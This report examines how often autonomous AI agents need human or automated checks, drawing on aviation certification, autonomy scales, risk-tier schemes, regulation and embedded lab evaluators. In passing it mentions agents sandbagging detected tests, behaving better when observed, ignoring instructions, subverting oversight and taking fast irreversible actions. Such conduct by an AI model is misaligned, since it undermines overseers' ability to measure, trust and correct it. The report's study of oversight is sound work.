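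Researchers don't yet know how reliable agents are over hours or days, how quickly errors build up in sessions that long, or what should count as completing one successfully. Existing benchmarks last minutes, and Rabanser and colleagues list longer sessions as an open problem. Tests of longer sessions would need environments that persist for days, realistic interruptions and credit for partial progress.

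Classical reliability engineering also requires a known mix of tasks, which a general-purpose agent doesn't have. The invented company is in a better position, because last year's invoices are a fair sample of next year's. It can replay them in several full-length runs, with reworded instructions and simulated bank failures.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation should require minimum scores before it moves an agent from a trial to live use, and higher ones for agents that work without a person. Aviation has done something similar for decades.

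### The precedent of twin-engine aircraft

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner stops, the crew has to reach an airport on the other. US rules therefore kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport at single-engine speed. *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how the agency relaxed the limit. It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, up to 120 minutes in 1985 and up to 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes, but only in the North Pacific and only when conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight.

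Each extension depended on how often engines shut down in flight. The FAA's *Appendix K* to 14 CFR Part 25, the airworthiness rules for large aircraft, sets the maximum rates in the table. The last column is calculated from those rates, assuming that the engines fail independently.

| Permitted flying time from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine fails on the longest diversion |
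|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 (for 240 minutes) |

The required rate fell faster than the permitted diversion time rose, so the longest permitted diversion became safer with each extension. An aircraft that qualifies for 120 minutes with a rate above 0.02 also needs a list of corrections that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

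The normal route to approval requires at least 250,000 engine-hours of service. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, that amounts to five shutdowns, too few to rule out a true rate twice as high. The FAA therefore also generally requires manufacturers to find and correct the cause of each shutdown. Under the guidance before 2007, airlines also normally needed 12 months' experience at 120 minutes before they could fly at 180.

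Approval isn't permanent either. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations, manufacturers must report shutdown rates every month, or every quarter if the rate has stayed low enough. If the rate rises above the limit, the FAA asks what they are doing about it and can withdraw the approval. By the FAA's count, extended flights by twin-engine aircraft grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level.

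A company could copy the method, but the evidence about agents is weaker, partly because agents change more often than engines. An airline could spend a year at one stage and still be flying the same engine at the next, whereas a developer may replace an agent's model within the year. Rabanser and colleagues warn that each update can change an agent's reliability in ways that its accuracy doesn't reveal.

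Unlike an engine, an agent may also behave differently when it is tested. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect, and an agent might equally be more careful when it appears to be under observation. An agent's recorded error rate also includes only the errors that somebody found, whereas the engine shutdown rate includes nearly every shutdown, because a crew notices at once when an engine stops.

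The FAA also has a process for new aircraft without a service record, which it introduced with the Boeing 777. The manufacturer must fly the longest permitted diversions, including some on one engine. The equivalent for an agent is a full-length trial in which testers deliberately break something partway through.

### How to lengthen a run in stages

Suppose the invented company checks for wrong matching rules every four hours and wants to check only once, at the end of an eight-hour night. With the earlier costs of $50 per check and $400 per hour of undetected error, the best interval between checks rises to seven hours if the hazard rate falls to 0.005 per hour, a quarter of the present estimate.

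1. **Set the target in advance.** Write down the new run length, what counts as a failure and the highest acceptable failure rate. Here the target is 0.005 wrong rules per hour.
2. **Measure the catch rate with planted errors.** With perfect checks, the company would need 3/0.005, or 600, clean hours, which is 75 nights. If the checks catch 70% of wrong rules, it needs about 107 nights.
3. **Collect the clean hours at the present length.** Include busy nights, new suppliers and unusual invoices, and keep the model, instructions and tools the same.
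4. **Try the longer run without real consequences.** Let the agent work for the full eight hours but hold all payments until someone has checked them. Compare the number of errors per hour in the two halves of the night.
5. **Extend the run for part of the work and for a limited time.** The company might begin with small payments to established suppliers, for three months.
6. **Review the results before going further.** If the record is still good, include more of the work or try the next length, but don't more than double the length at once. Continue planting errors and doing second reviews.

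The comparison in step 4 takes about 70 errors to detect a doubling of the error rate reliably. If the agent makes one error a night, 20 trial nights will produce only about 20. A split of 7 in the first half and 13 in the second would suggest that the rate doubles, but it could easily be chance. The company can collect errors faster by replaying old batches in several copies of the system at once, with the invoices in random order.

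Step 5 follows the logic of aircraft certification. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that about 1,000 test flights can't justify a prediction about the 100 million or more flights that an aircraft type may make over its lifetime. They may be enough to justify a prediction about a small fleet's first six months, and that experience then supports a prediction about a larger fleet over the next six months. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this approach for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of deployment to a cautious forecast over a limited period.

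The company has little reason to hurry. If the hazard rate has fallen to 0.005, moving from four hours to eight saves about $18 a night. A company that had to wake someone for each check would save more, but it could instead hold the payments until morning.

### When to shorten it again

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model | Return to the shortest run and start a new count of clean hours |
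| New tools or permissions | Use the shortest run for every job that could involve them |
| New kind of task | Start that task at the shortest run and leave the others alone |
| Missed error | Shorten the run at once, then find out why the checks missed it |
| Falling catch rate | Recalculate the interval with the lower rate and repair the check |

Evidence from before a change should still count, but for much less. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving vehicle moves to less demanding conditions, and 1,000 old scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 new ones. At that rate, the company's 75 clean nights would count as nine. A new model is arguably a bigger change than new driving conditions, so nine may be too high.

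A missed error affects the count as well as the run length. If the company finds a wrong matching rule after 600 otherwise clean hours, the upper bound on the hazard rate rises from 0.005 to about 0.008 per hour. Getting back to 0.005 would take about 950 hours in total, with no further wrong rules. The company should also add the error to its planted set, because its checks missed it.

A falling catch rate is harder to recognise, because if the manager finds 21 of 30 planted errors one month and 15 the next, the difference could still be chance. The company should shorten the run anyway while it plants more errors, because a few weeks of extra checks do little harm compared with months of relying on a check that no longer works.

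The company may not notice when its model changes. Litvak found that several of the model names used in the peer-review tests were undated, which means the provider can point them to a newer version without changing the name. The company should use a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one. It should also have the payment program compare the version in use with the one named in the approval for longer runs, or in an autonomy certificate if the company has one. If they differ, the program should go back to the shortest run.

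## Assign the deployment to an autonomy level and a risk tier

To calculate a check interval, a company needs a measured hazard rate, a price for each kind of error and a tested catch rate. The invented company can collect these for one invoice agent, but a large organisation can't do so for every agent. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of the bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents, in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Such an organisation can sort its agents into a few classes and require the same safeguards for every agent in a class. The classes have to be simple because engineers, lawyers and risk managers all use them. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who designed such a scheme at ExxonMobil, warn in *Separating Capability from Permission* that people will apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it.

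Setting check intervals by class is less precise than calculating one for each agent. Suppose the hazard rate times the hourly harm varies by a factor of 100 within a class. An interval that suits the middle of the class is then too long for the riskiest agent and too short for the least risky, by a factor of 3.2 in both cases. Each costs 74% more than it would with its own interval. That may still be cheaper than measuring every agent, provided the classes reflect what makes agents need more checking.

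### The autonomy scales

People have ranked machines by how much they do alone since at least 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. The best-known successor is SAE J3016, a standard that defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car combines several automated functions but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3, it drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4, it needs no driver under those conditions.

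*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving-automation scale to AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on the user's role instead.

| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Agent's independence (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Acts only as a person dictates |
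| 1 | Operator: directs the work and asks for help | Does one task alone, the rest under direct oversight |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the work and can take over | Does a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take control |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice while the agent leads | Does most tasks but needs a person for critical decisions |
| 4 | Approver: removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Does everything alone in certain circumstances |
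| 5 | Observer: can only watch or switch the agent off | Does everything without oversight or control |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough at level 1, while level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override the agent. Autonomy alone is a poor measure of risk, since an agent that plays a board game without supervision can't do much damage. They therefore also rate an agent's power to affect its environment, the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks.

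The same level number can mean different things on different autonomy scales. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent emails, ran commands and managed files without supervision, but places them at only level 2 of Mirsky's scale. Level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a task exceeds its competence and hand it over, so a low level on this scale can be a reason for more checking. A company that used the number in a rule based on another scale might check these agents too little.

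Whether someone approves an action is also separate from whether anyone can undo it, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out. A payment to the wrong account is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can set the same model with the same tools to work at any of their five autonomy levels by changing when it must consult the user. They propose *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment.

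To get a certificate, a developer would send a working agent to an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit evaluator. The developer would also submit an *autonomy case*, which is evidence that the agent operates at the stated level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later changed the model, tools or environment, it would have to renew the certificate, although a minor change might need only a quick review.

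Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far a developer designed the agent to work without help, but the test they suggest measures how much help the agent needs. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches the required success rate, it is at level 5. If it fails, the testers add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it succeeds. An agent that runs alone and makes many mistakes could therefore get a low level, even though nobody would be helping it in real use.

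### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

Reading an agent's code is cheaper and safer than testing it because nobody has to run the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers rated each application low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, when it consults a person and how well people can see what it does. Many of the ratings came from specific settings, such as the one that determines whether an agent always asks for human input, asks only about when to stop, or never asks.

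Eight of the ten applications got the highest rating for actions, which meant they could run arbitrary code. Seven were rated as never consulting the user. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools.

One setting limits how many rounds of interaction the agents can have, which is close to a limit on run length. Three applications had no such limit. But any limit above one round gets the same rating, whether it is two rounds or 10,000.

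Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how people and agents interact. Cihon and colleagues accept that inspecting code misses behaviour that appears only in use. The invented company could inspect the code at every release to confirm that the payment program still requires an approval, but this wouldn't show whether the manager reads what she approves.

### Letting the highest score decide

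Risk-tier frameworks combine autonomy with other information to decide which safeguards an agent needs. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, set out this procedure:

1. Record the agent's type, industry and region, and use a checklist to establish whether it is really an agent. None of this affects the tier.
2. Choose one of Feng and colleagues' five levels.
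3. Score the agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions. They include its authority to act, the systems it can reach, how many people an error could affect, whether its actions are reversible and how sensitive its data are.
4. Put the agent in Tier 3 if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy is at level 5. Otherwise, put it in Tier 2 if any dimension scores 2. Tier 1 requires a 1 on every dimension.
5. Apply the tier's safeguards. Those for Tier 1 include documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Examples for Tier 2 are a kill switch and enhanced monitoring, and examples for Tier 3 are outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators.

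The rules also include an average score of 1.5 as a threshold for Tier 2, but this makes no difference because the average can't reach 1.5 unless at least one dimension scores 2, which already puts the agent in Tier 2.

One objection to Liu and colleagues' rule is that a single high score can put a useful product under the strictest controls. They reply that low risks elsewhere shouldn't offset a serious one, and that identifying it early helps developers build safeguards. But the rule does little to distinguish between agents. Of their seven sample agents, four are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code is in Tier 2, although they expect Tier 1 in their own guide to coding assistants.

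The scores also depend heavily on judgment. The sample agent for transactions gets a 1 for authority to act, although the scoring guide gives a 3 to agents with full authority to execute transactions. A 3 would move it from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may reach different results.

### Separating capability from permission

Zheng and colleagues compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a job but still need permission. In their method, a company first rates what an agent can do, from C1 for a simple model or tool to C5 for a system that could run an entire operation. This rating limits the autonomy level the company may allow, from A1 to A5, so an agent rated C3 can't go above A3. The company then uses its existing risk questionnaire to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and chooses a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable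 even at A1, the company has to redesign the application.

At A1, the agent does small tasks when a person asks. At A2, it only gives advice. At A3, it can act, but each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it or some other protection against harm. At A4, a person sets the goals and limits but doesn't supervise individual steps, and some actions may be irreversible. At A5, the company delegates decisions to the agent within a policy. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

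ExxonMobil allows two of its systems less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could operate at A4, but the company limits it to A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could operate at A3, but the company allows it only to advise because a wrong decision about equipment in a well could be dangerous and hard to reverse.

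The same agent can therefore move up or down as the company's safeguards change, without a new assessment of its capability. However, these are two examples from the company that designed the scheme. Zheng and colleagues have not yet studied how consistently reviewers assign the levels.

### Making a claim that others can test

Hsu and colleagues use a *reliability profile* instead of a single risk score to describe an agent. The profile covers the agent's autonomy tier, its setting, the types of action it may and may not take, and the controls around it. They list 12 types of action, from reading data to creating other agents, and 55 possible controls.

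| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over if it can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests | A person is already doing the task |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Works through several steps, with approval for every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure | The person, after a handover |
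| T4 | Acts without approval within limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |

If nobody has specified the agent's limits or what happens when it can't continue, the agent gets status U (unprofiled). The company must then fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

The tier depends on what reviewers do in practice. For T2, the approval records must show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If they approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3. A company can test this by planting harmless but incorrect proposals, as it would to measure a catch rate.

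A profile also includes a rating of how strong its evidence is. At Level 1, the company compiles the profile from its own documents and settings. At Level 2, the company tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs those tests. The overall evidence level is the lowest among the profile's four parts. An agent that fails a critical safety requirement gets no profile, however good its average results are. In both worked examples, the profile expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

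This is the most demanding of the three schemes, but it is a working draft that its designers have not yet tested. They say it is still an open question how consistently different reviewers would assign the tiers.

### The invoice agent under each scheme

The table classifies the invented company's agent under two arrangements. In the first, the agent pays invoices overnight. In the second, it only prepares the payments, and the manager releases them in the morning.

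| Scheme | Agent pays during the night | Manager releases payments in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Tier 3 | Tier 2, if no dimension scores 3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 with enough protection, otherwise A4 | A3 |
| Hsu and colleagues | T4, with permission to move funds | T2 if she examines every payment, otherwise T3 |

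Liu and colleagues' scheme gives the night-time agent a 3 for its authority to make payments, its access to an outside bank and the difficulty of reversing a transfer. Zheng and colleagues' rules rate an agent C3 if it only carries out tasks people have defined, so it may not exceed A3. The company would have to show that its automated gate and spending limit protect well enough to replace approval.

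Hsu and colleagues would probably put the night-time agent at T4, because nobody is awake to take over. T4 requires a tested safe state, such as stopping all payments when the gate fails. Moving to T2 would require the manager to spend six hours on each night's payments. If she approved them all in ten minutes, the agent would be classed as T3 based on the records.

Having a person release the payments in the morning lowers the deployment's class in most of the schemes. The class stays the same in Feng and colleagues' scheme, which counts a person as an approver whether they sign off every payment or only deal with obstacles.

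### Whether run length affects the class

| Scheme | Run length | Number of actions | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Descriptions mention long tasks, without a figure | No | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Task length is a possible measure of goal complexity | Number of planned steps, for the same purpose | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Indirectly, through a score for risks that compound over time | No | No |
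| Zheng and colleagues | Only in the description of C5 | No | No |
| Hsu and colleagues | Not in the tier, but a time limit is an optional control | Not in the tier, but limits on steps and transactions are optional controls | Not in the tier, but tests at T3 time the handover to a person |

Liu and colleagues' guide to coding assistants has a category for agents that work for more than 30 minutes, but the category doesn't affect the tier. Zheng and colleagues mention run length as a design choice. In the system that repairs drilling data, each specialised agent typically reasons through only three or four steps, because AI models become less reliable over longer chains of reasoning.

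*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) does include a check interval in its scoring system for financial agents. At level 3 of its five-level autonomy scale, a person reviews summaries of the agent's actions daily. At level 4, the agent refers exceptions to a person and nobody reviews routine actions. Both versions of the invoice agent would be at level 3, but a daily review would cover 360 payments by the original and 1,440 by the version with four subagents, which works eight times as fast for half as many hours.

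Agents in the same class can therefore need very different amounts of checking. The interval formula gives a check every 3.5 hours for the original agent and every 27 minutes for the version with subagents. Hsu and colleagues' profile would record the ability to create subagents, and Darapaneni and colleagues put any agent that can delegate at level five of six. But if the company got the same speed from a faster model, neither scheme would show any change in what the agent may do.

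### Objections and replies

A single autonomy level can hide differences between an agent's tasks, so *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) measures autonomy relative to task complexity. Averages also hide these differences. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. This could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of every project, or all of some projects and none of others. The paper recommends reporting automation levels for each category of task and flagging any line of research in which AI leads every task.

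Darapaneni and colleagues would choose a level for each class of task by balancing the expected harm against the cost of review. The invented company could let its agent pay established suppliers without approval but require the manager's approval for new bank accounts. This recovers some of the lost detail but gives the company more classes to maintain.

Another objection is that companies will choose whatever answers give them a lower tier. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this incentive, so they require evidence for each claim and treat an agent without it as unprofiled. Narayanan and Nagaraj require the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign the harm score. That rule is more useful here than their proof that adding tools can't by itself raise an agent's tier in their system. They say this property closes off one way to game the score, but a company that wants fewer checks would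 try to lower its tier.

A company might also split one risky agent into several that look harmless. Liu and colleagues assign a group of agents the highest risk tier of any member, which works only if at least one member is risky by itself. Hsu and colleagues test the whole group, because agents that separately retrieve data, prepare a transaction and submit it can together do what none could do alone.

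Some people object to autonomy levels because autonomy is a design choice, not a property of the model. Feng and colleagues agree that it is a design choice, so their certificates cover the environment as well as the agent. An agent may still exceed its permitted level unless software enforces the limit, because agents sometimes ignore their instructions.

### A table that sets the check interval

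A company can add run length to any of these schemes by making a table. The one below is an invented example. Its columns give the length of the whole job, which may include several unattended runs. Each cell gives the longest interval between checks, the checker, and the evidence required beforehand. A clean run is one without a serious failure.

| Harm from an undetected error | Job of up to 1 hour | Job of 1 to 8 hours | Job of more than 8 hours |
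|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 an hour, all reversible | End of job; automated test; sample of past work | End of job; automated test; sample of past work | 8 hours; automated test and a person's sample; one full-length trial |
| $50 to $1,000 an hour, or single losses the company can afford | End of job; automated test and AI reviewer; 45 clean runs | 2 hours; automated test and AI reviewer; 45 clean full-length runs | 2 hours; the same, plus a person every 8 hours; 299 clean full-length runs |
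| More than $1,000 an hour, or a loss the company can't afford | 30 minutes; AI reviewer and a person; 299 clean runs | 30 minutes; AI reviewer and a person; 299 clean full-length runs | No live access: a person releases the finished work; 299 clean full-length trials |

The two-hour and eight-hour limits are results of the interval formula, rounded down, for a $50 check, a hazard rate of 0.02 per hour and the highest hourly harm in the row. The 30-minute limit is a judgment, because the formula isn't suitable for losses a company can't afford. Longer jobs require stronger evidence because an agent that does well on short runs may not do well on long ones. A record of 45 runs without a failure supports a failure rate below 5%, and 299 such runs support a rate below 1%. Irreversible actions may also need a gate, whatever the interval.

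The original invoice agent, where a wrong matching rule costs $400 an hour, belongs in the middle cell. Using that class's two-hour schedule costs $36 a night more than the four-hour schedule the company calculated specifically for this agent. With four subagents, the same error costs $3,200 an hour, so the agent moves to the bottom row and needs a check every 30 minutes.

The boundaries give teams an incentive to understate harm. A team that estimates the harm at $990 an hour can wait two hours between checks, but at $1,010 it can wait only 30 minutes. Someone outside the team should therefore set the figure.

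## Write the requirement into law, guidance or contract

A company that sets its own check intervals can lengthen them whenever work gets busy. A law or a contract can hold the company to them, and official guidance gives customers and courts a standard to judge it by. But the EU's AI Act, Singapore's framework for agents, the work on agents at the US standards institute NIST and the US brokerage regulator's guidance all leave open how long an agent may run between checks.

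### What official texts require

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The 2026 amendments delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

From then on, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, overrule it and stop it. Under Article 14, these measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The system must log events automatically, and the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The deployer must also assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority, monitor the system and suspend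 it if it becomes dangerous.

Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because these deadlines start at discovery, they don't shorten the time it takes to detect an incident. A provider that takes eight months to find an error can still meet the 15-day deadline by reporting it a week later.

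The Act's rules for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, come closest to regulating run length. These systems must log when each use starts and ends, and two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the Act doesn't limit how long a use may last.

A check interval could still become binding indirectly, through the provider's instructions. Deployers have to follow these instructions, which must describe the oversight measures and how often the system needs maintenance. If a provider wrote that someone must check its agent every two hours, a deployer that waited all night would be breaking the law. However, providers have a commercial reason to write something vaguer. None of this applies to the invented company's invoice agent, because paying suppliers isn't on the high-risk list.

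Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to restrict what an agent can reach, to decide when a person must approve its work, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether human oversight is effective. An organisation would have to measure something like a catch rate to follow the last piece of advice, but the framework doesn't set a minimum.

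In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, including how to limit and monitor their access. In February it started an initiative on agent standards, and another part of NIST proposed a project on how agents prove their identity and permissions. These efforts are also voluntary and concern security more than the quality of an agent's work. They still matter for checking, because a log is of little use if it doesn't show which agent acted and on whose authority.

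The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, discusses AI agents in its 2026 oversight report. The risks it lists include agents acting without human validation and approval, and decisions with too many steps to audit easily. It suggests firms consider where to put a person in the loop and how to track what agents do. The report creates no new duties, but a broker's existing duty to supervise its business applies whether a person or an agent does the work.

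### Six forms a duty could take

| Form of duty | Who can verify it | How a company could comply on paper only | What happens as models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on unattended time | Anyone with logs that the company can't alter | Count a click as a check | Faster agents do more between checks |
| Human approval of named actions | Auditor with the approval records | Approve everything in seconds | The list misses new tools, and approvals pile up |
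| Required catch rate | Outside tester who may plant errors | Plant easy errors | The target keeps its meaning, but the planted errors need updating |
| Evidence before a longer run | Auditor with the trial records | Choose easy batches or use a weak check | Each new model makes the evidence out of date |
| Logs and incident deadlines | Regulator, for incidents that somebody found | Store logs that nobody reads | Logs outgrow what people can read |
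| Liability for the result | Court, after the harm | Run the agent through a subsidiary with few assets | Companies adapt their own checks, but causes may get harder to prove |

A time cap is the easiest requirement to verify. EU law makes lorry drivers take a break after four and a half hours at the wheel, and a tachograph in the cab records whether they do. A fixed number of hours suits drivers because they tire at much the same rate even in a new lorry. But as agents get faster, they can make more payments in the same time, so their cap should count payments as well as hours.

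Only a required catch rate for planted errors directly measures whether a check works, but it is hard to decide who should choose the errors. A company would be tempted to choose easy ones, and if a regulator published a standard set, developers could train their checkers on it. An outside tester who draws on recent incidents and arrives unannounced avoids both problems but costs more.

A rule that requires evidence before longer runs can discourage companies from adopting better models. A company whose old model has 45 clean runs may avoid switching, because the new model would have to start again with short runs. The rule needs some way to give partial weight to evidence from the old model.

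Liability needs the least updating, because the company chooses its own checks and pays if they fail. But it works only when somebody discovers the error, traces it to the company and can collect the money. It can also leave out whole groups of victims. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, individuals can claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but a supplier whose invoice went unpaid would get nothing.

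### The dispute over mandatory approval

Anthropic argued in its February study that it is too early for rules to prescribe how people and agents interact. It wrote that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer rules based on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

Anthropic's best evidence came six months later, when testers in its experiment blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The user data from February are weaker support, because they don't show that interrupting catches more errors. Most of the evidence comes from software, which Anthropic concedes in a footnote is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. In law, medicine or finance, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it.

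Being able to intervene also doesn't protect against a fast, irreversible action. Nobody watching the screen at PocketOS could have read the agent's command, understood it and pressed stop within nine seconds. A company can also meet this standard only formally, for example by giving a stop button to a manager who is asleep while the agent runs.

These objections support mandatory approval for only a few actions, such as payments to new or changed accounts. A rule that names the actions that need approval could therefore satisfy both sides, provided it lets a tested program give approval in cases that people judge badly.

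Some people object to leaving the choice to companies, because a company will check too little when others bear the harm. We can use the interval formula to estimate roughly how much this matters. If the invented company bore only a quarter of the harm from a wrong matching rule, it would check every seven hours instead of every 3.5, and the total cost to everyone would rise from $28 to $35 an hour. If it bore 1%, it would check every 35 hours, and the total would be $143 an hour. Companies' own incentives are therefore tolerable when they bear a good part of the harm, but very poor when others bear almost all of it.

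Anthropic's test incidents are the best real example of this, because organisations that hadn't noticed the intrusions couldn't have complained or sued. Concern for reputation can also discipline companies, and Anthropic did disclose the incidents, but an error can damage a company's reputation only if people learn about it.

Another objection is that nominal oversight protects the company and exposes the overseer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest an automated system tends to absorb the blame for its failures, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised how Uber supervised its drivers.

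*Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece by the software vendor Unless, argues that "a human stays in the loop" is easy to write and usually means that a person clicks yes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before using the algorithm.

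Defenders of human oversight can reply that a good rule also protects the overseer. The AI Act partly does this by requiring that overseers have competence, training and authority, though it sets no minimum time for reviewing each decision. A rule can also state that a reviewer's approval doesn't shift liability from the company to the reviewer, which gives the company a reason to find out whether its reviewers catch anything.

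### Agents inside AI companies

Outsiders know the least about the agents that AI companies use for their own research. The AI Act exempts research and development on a system before it reaches the market. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to report to a state office, normally every three months, with summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But each company writes both the assessment and the summary.

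Tests of a finished model don't fill the gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught this year's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, and a tester who receives only the model can't examine those.

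*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure whether human review keeps pace with automated AI research. It defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap, because agents produce more work to review, people lose hands-on knowledge of the code, and companies may employ fewer researchers. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and free researchers from routine work. But a company might use that time to build more capable models instead of reviewing.

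As an invented example, suppose agents' output doubles in a year while the hours people spend reviewing it grow by 20%. Each piece of work then gets 40% less human review time. To show such a change, a company would have to track how its researchers divide their time, which is one of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. Others include how often the company uses AI for high-stakes decisions, what its agents have permission to do, how often they try to subvert oversight, and how well past oversight worked.

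The last of these is closest to a catch rate, but Chan and colleagues expect it to take companies the most effort. Their list of promising candidates for confidential reports to governments includes high-stakes use, subversion incidents and spending on computing, but not this measure. A government that collected only the listed figures would learn how much work AI does, but not what share of ordinary errors people catch. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could receive the figures as industry-wide totals. That would protect trade secrets but could hide one company with very poor review among several with good review.

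### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Another solution is to let outsiders work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a first phase with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

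The table compares three of these arrangements. The terms for METR at Anthropic come from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), which quotes the October announcement at length. Those for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The rest come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

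| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Training, tests and internal use, within an agreed scope | A few models, selected tests and past records |
| Company's rights | No veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model designs | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redaction of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
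| Evaluator's rights | Can say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Can explain how redactions limit its conclusions | Can report which requests for access OpenAI refused |

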